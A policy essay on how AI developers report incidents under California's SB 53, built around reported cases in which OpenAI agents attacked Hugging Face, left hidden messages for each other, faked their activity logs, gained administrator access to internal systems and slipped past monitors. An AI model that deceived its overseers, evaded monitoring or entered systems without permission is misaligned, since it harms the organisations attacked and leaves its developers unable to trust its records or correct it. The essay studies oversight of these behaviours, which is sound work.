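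OpenAI claims that it learned of the Hugging Face attack only when Hugging Face told it, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. California alleges that by then the company had ignored or missed several weeks of signs that its agents were misusing other organisations' resources. OpenAI has acknowledged detecting irregular activity as early as May, according to Mission Local. If so, staff had noticed something but did not recognise what it meant, much like the NASA team who saw water in a helmet and blamed a drink bag.

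Outsiders also discovered other events first. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI to agents that had hijacked a German website in May. The company had not disclosed the hijacking. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* notes that developers often disclosed such events weeks or months late, sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, disclosed that OpenAI's agents had made unauthorised edits and sent it millions of automated requests, which it believes may have contributed to a partial outage in May.

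Developers may miss events partly because they leave much of the monitoring to software. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, told Congress that many frontier developers mainly use other AI systems to monitor the models they are testing, or restrain the models with written instructions (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). People could hardly read the records of thousands of agents without such help, but a monitoring system can miss events that its designers did not anticipate.

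### Why SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face attack

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. Nobody was hurt, and nobody has suggested damage close to $1 billion. This seems to rule out every part of the definition except the part on deception.

The law's exclusion for safety evaluations appears only in the part of the definition on deception, and covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". This is narrower than KQED's account, which said the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, a test of how well its models could hack. Such a test is not obviously designed to elicit deception of the developer. The exclusion would also not apply if a model injured someone during an evaluation because the developer had lost control of it.

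There is some evidence that the agents deceived OpenAI. METR found that they had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their own activity logs. To be reportable, the deception would also have to demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk, which lawyers could dispute. An attack on a company by hundreds of agents for more than two days might show that a far more destructive attack has become more likely, but these agents were apparently looking for the answers to a test. Snow spoke roughly two weeks before METR published its findings, so the state's public position cannot have been based on them.

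Cal OES may well have been right, but the decision depended on a judgement about risk that the developer has to make first under SB 53. If the developer sees no increase in catastrophic risk, it sends no report and Cal OES has nothing to review.

### Who has to be told, and how soon

OpenAI told the Australian government about the Medicare incident 84 days after it happened. Without the date on which OpenAI noticed the incident, the delay in detecting it cannot be separated from the delay in reporting it. If OpenAI discovered the incident in June, it kept the information from the government for most of the summer. If it discovered the incident on 5 September while searching old logs, it told the government within five days, which would be fairly prompt.

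In the case of the false homicide tip, Anthropic's nine days would have been within California's 15-day limit but well over New York's 72 hours, if either law had covered the event and the police had been the right recipient. The police would not have been the right recipient under SB 53, because the tip posed no imminent risk of death or serious injury. Without such a risk, a developer has to report only to Cal OES, which may pass the report to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. SB 53 doesn't then require the developer to tell city police, a foreign government or a private company whose systems a model has entered. With a broader definition, California might therefore have learned of the Medicare incident, but the law would still not have ensured that anyone told the Australian government.

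The organisation affected by an incident often needs to know about it sooner than the regulator does. Hugging Face could shut out the intruders because it saw them itself, but a website owner who notices nothing may leave a weakness open for months. The regulator mainly needs to see patterns across developers, so a few days' delay matters less. A law could set separate deadlines for notifying the affected organisation and the regulator.

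### More than 80 losses of control

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The state alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents over 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew of. According to the complaint, the company answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. The lawsuit relies on California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not on SB 53's penalty for failing to report.

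The figure of 80 is higher than both the number OpenAI had disclosed and the number outside researchers had found, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appeared to single it out over a challenge every major AI laboratory had identified, and that it had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office. In response to the earlier subpoena, OpenAI said it had notified affected organisations and published its findings, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. No court has yet decided which account is right.

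According to Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had bypassed monitors and safeguards, while OpenAI had recently disclosed six cases of "unexpected or concerning behavior". Dividing six by 80, or by tens of thousands, would not give a reporting rate, because the figures count different things. The six cases include models that covered up mistakes and made up data, the 80 are losses of control, and the tens of thousands seem to be mostly behaviour in internal tests that caused no known harm. Without a shared definition of an incident, the same company could truthfully report any of these numbers.

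### A dispute about OpenAI's own rules

SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking this rule when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI had classified the model as a high cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project said that OpenAI's framework required safeguards to prevent such models from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that the company did not appear to have put these in place.

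Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that OpenAI denied the accusation. The company said the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with the ability to work independently for long periods, an ability it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked. It admitted that its framework was "ambiguous" on this point and that it had no definitive way to measure such independence. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous. The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

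In September, the Midas Project complained again, this time that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publish (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). Neither complaint is about a missing incident report, but in the first, OpenAI wrote the rule, measured whether its model met the condition, and interpreted the wording when outsiders objected. Incident reporting has the same problem, and it leaves outsiders in a weaker position, because the Midas Project could at least read the framework and see that OpenAI had released the model.

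### Proposals for a broader duty

In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Developers would have to monitor these models for potential serious incidents, which OpenAI defined as behaviour that might get past a third party's security and expose that party's confidential data. This would combine a duty to report incidents with a duty to look for them. SB 53 now imposes the second duty only loosely, by requiring large developers to describe in their frameworks how they identify critical safety incidents.

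Eighteen days earlier, Hugging Face's chief executive had asked for mandatory disclosure of such attacks. Calvin welcomed OpenAI's request, though he found it "a little funny" that the company recalled supporting SB 53. Pranav Dixit of Business Insider suggested a more cynical reading, in which OpenAI advertises how powerful its unreleased models are and then takes credit for restraining them. The request should be judged on its content, whatever the motive.

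OpenAI's definition would clearly cover the Hugging Face attack and probably the Medicare incident. It would probably not cover the visa applications or the homicide tip, because the models used forms open to the public. It might also leave out one of the more serious allegations in California's complaint, that agents had gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI, because those systems do not belong to a third party.

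On 18 September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI both sent proposals in October. Each supported broader reporting that would include cases where models bypass restrictions or exceed their authority, according to *Anthropic и OpenAI предложили разные способы остановки опасных ИИ* (2026). This would cover far more than the definition OpenAI had suggested in August.

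On 18 November, Newsom published the recommendations of a four-member expert panel. The panel wants the state to expand incident reporting and cut the deadline for critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). It also recommends requiring independent testing at every stage of training and deployment, as Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly to put "full incident reporting" into law, but the recommendations are still proposals.

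If broader rules made tens of thousands of internal incidents reportable within 48 hours, Cal OES might be unable to review them all, like the FAA staff who could not review every alert from their radar software. At 30 minutes each, 20,000 reports a year would occupy five or six officials full-time, and a hurried reader could easily miss the few that mattered. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) includes how to triage such information among the design choices California faces. One solution would be to require immediate reports of any unauthorised access to outside systems and quarterly summaries of other incidents.

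### Reasons to expect reliable reporting

Very few companies train models with more than 10^26 operations, so a regulator could get to know each of them well. OSHA audited about 250 of 130,000 hazardous workplaces a year, whereas a team of 20 inspectors could visit every frontier developer several times a year. Finding inspectors with the right expertise may be harder. The field is small enough that one contributor to *Trust but Verify* has since joined Cal OES and another Anthropic.

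AI developers also have unusually detailed records. After the Hugging Face attack, METR could establish that around 1,200 agents had found a hidden message board and 700 had joined the attack. Hardly any chemical plant could reconstruct an accident in that much detail. Anthropic apparently still had enough data in late September to find a visa application from May. With such records, developers can discover an event long after everyone has overlooked it, provided that the agents cannot alter the records. The faked logs at OpenAI show that this condition is not always met.

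The companies have also disclosed a good deal without any legal duty to do so. Disclosing the visa applications is probably the best evidence of candour, because the State Department had not processed any of them and might never have found out who sent them. On 16 September, OpenAI published a framework for disclosing incidents and promised to err on the side of transparency "even when significance is uncertain", according to Reuters. Still, these disclosures came while prosecutors, journalists and legislators were paying close attention, and companies may be less forthcoming once that attention fades.

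SB 53 forbids developers from retaliating against certain employees who disclose a violation of the law or a serious danger from a catastrophic risk, and lets those employees sue. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The news agency ANI reported in September that Anthropic and OpenAI have also promised to let outside evaluators work inside the companies. These evaluators could see events that are never made public, but their usefulness will depend on whether they may report those events to a regulator.

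### Reasons for doubt

SB 53 protects whistleblowers only if they are employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who came across an unreported incident while repairing a server would probably not qualify, nor would a contractor like the inspector who exposed TEPCO's hidden cracks. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. Newsom's panel wants to add contractors and former employees. The law also defines incidents narrowly, so an employee who reveals an event that is neither reportable nor a sign of catastrophic risk has little protection under SB 53, though other California laws may help.

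The commercial stakes are far larger than the American fines. Under the reporting condition from the theory section, a self-interested firm reports only if the chance of discovery exceeds C/(C + F). If a report would delay a new model at a cost of $100 million, that threshold would be about 99% with California's maximum fine of $1 million and 97% with New York's $3 million. An EU fine of 3% on a company with $20 billion in revenue would be $600 million, which would lower the threshold to about 14%. Developers also risk lawsuits and lost trust if they conceal an incident, so their incentive to report is stronger than the American fines alone would create. But an incident that stays inside the company is much less likely to be discovered than an attack on Hugging Face.

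Outside evaluators do not solve this problem if the company decides what they may examine. METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, investigated the Hugging Face attack only because OpenAI allowed it. OpenAI limited them to activity from 26 June to 13 July, and they agreed not to examine how effective its safeguards had been or how well it had responded. Their report could therefore explain what the agents did but not what OpenAI's staff had known in May. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so they can keep working with them. Newsom's panel suggests that the state might assign the evaluators itself, similar to the reform that made auditors in Gujarat more honest. Anthropic has proposed paying them from a common fund that the state would manage.

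The public cannot read the reports, which makes outside checks even harder. Hugging Face, for example, could not look up what a developer had told Cal OES about an attack on Hugging Face's own systems. A report might describe a weakness that other attackers could exploit, which is a good reason to keep some details secret. But Cal OES could publish the date, developer and type of each incident without revealing how it happened.

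### No published counts

No state appears to have published the number of reports it has received. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must produce an annual summary with anonymous and aggregated information. In August 2026, the State of California's official list of these summaries, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, showed none filed. New York's duty has not yet begun. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

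A count of zero reported incidents would be ambiguous, as with New York City's hiring algorithms. It could mean that no event met the definition, or that developers had misjudged or concealed several incidents.

No regulator is known to have carried out a completeness test on a frontier developer. A regulator could collect events from website owners' complaints, independent researchers' findings and the security logs of organisations whose systems models have entered, then check whether each event appears in the developer's internal record. The overlap would also allow a capture–recapture estimate of the total number of events. Suppose a developer has listed 80 losses of control and outsiders have found 12, eight of which are on the developer's list. The estimated total is 80 × 12 / 8 = 120. The two lists together contain 84 different events, so about 36 would be on neither. The true number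 would probably be higher, because the developer and outsiders are both most likely to notice conspicuous events. To make this rough estimate for OpenAI, California would need the company's full list of incidents, which, according to the state's complaint, OpenAI has refused to provide.
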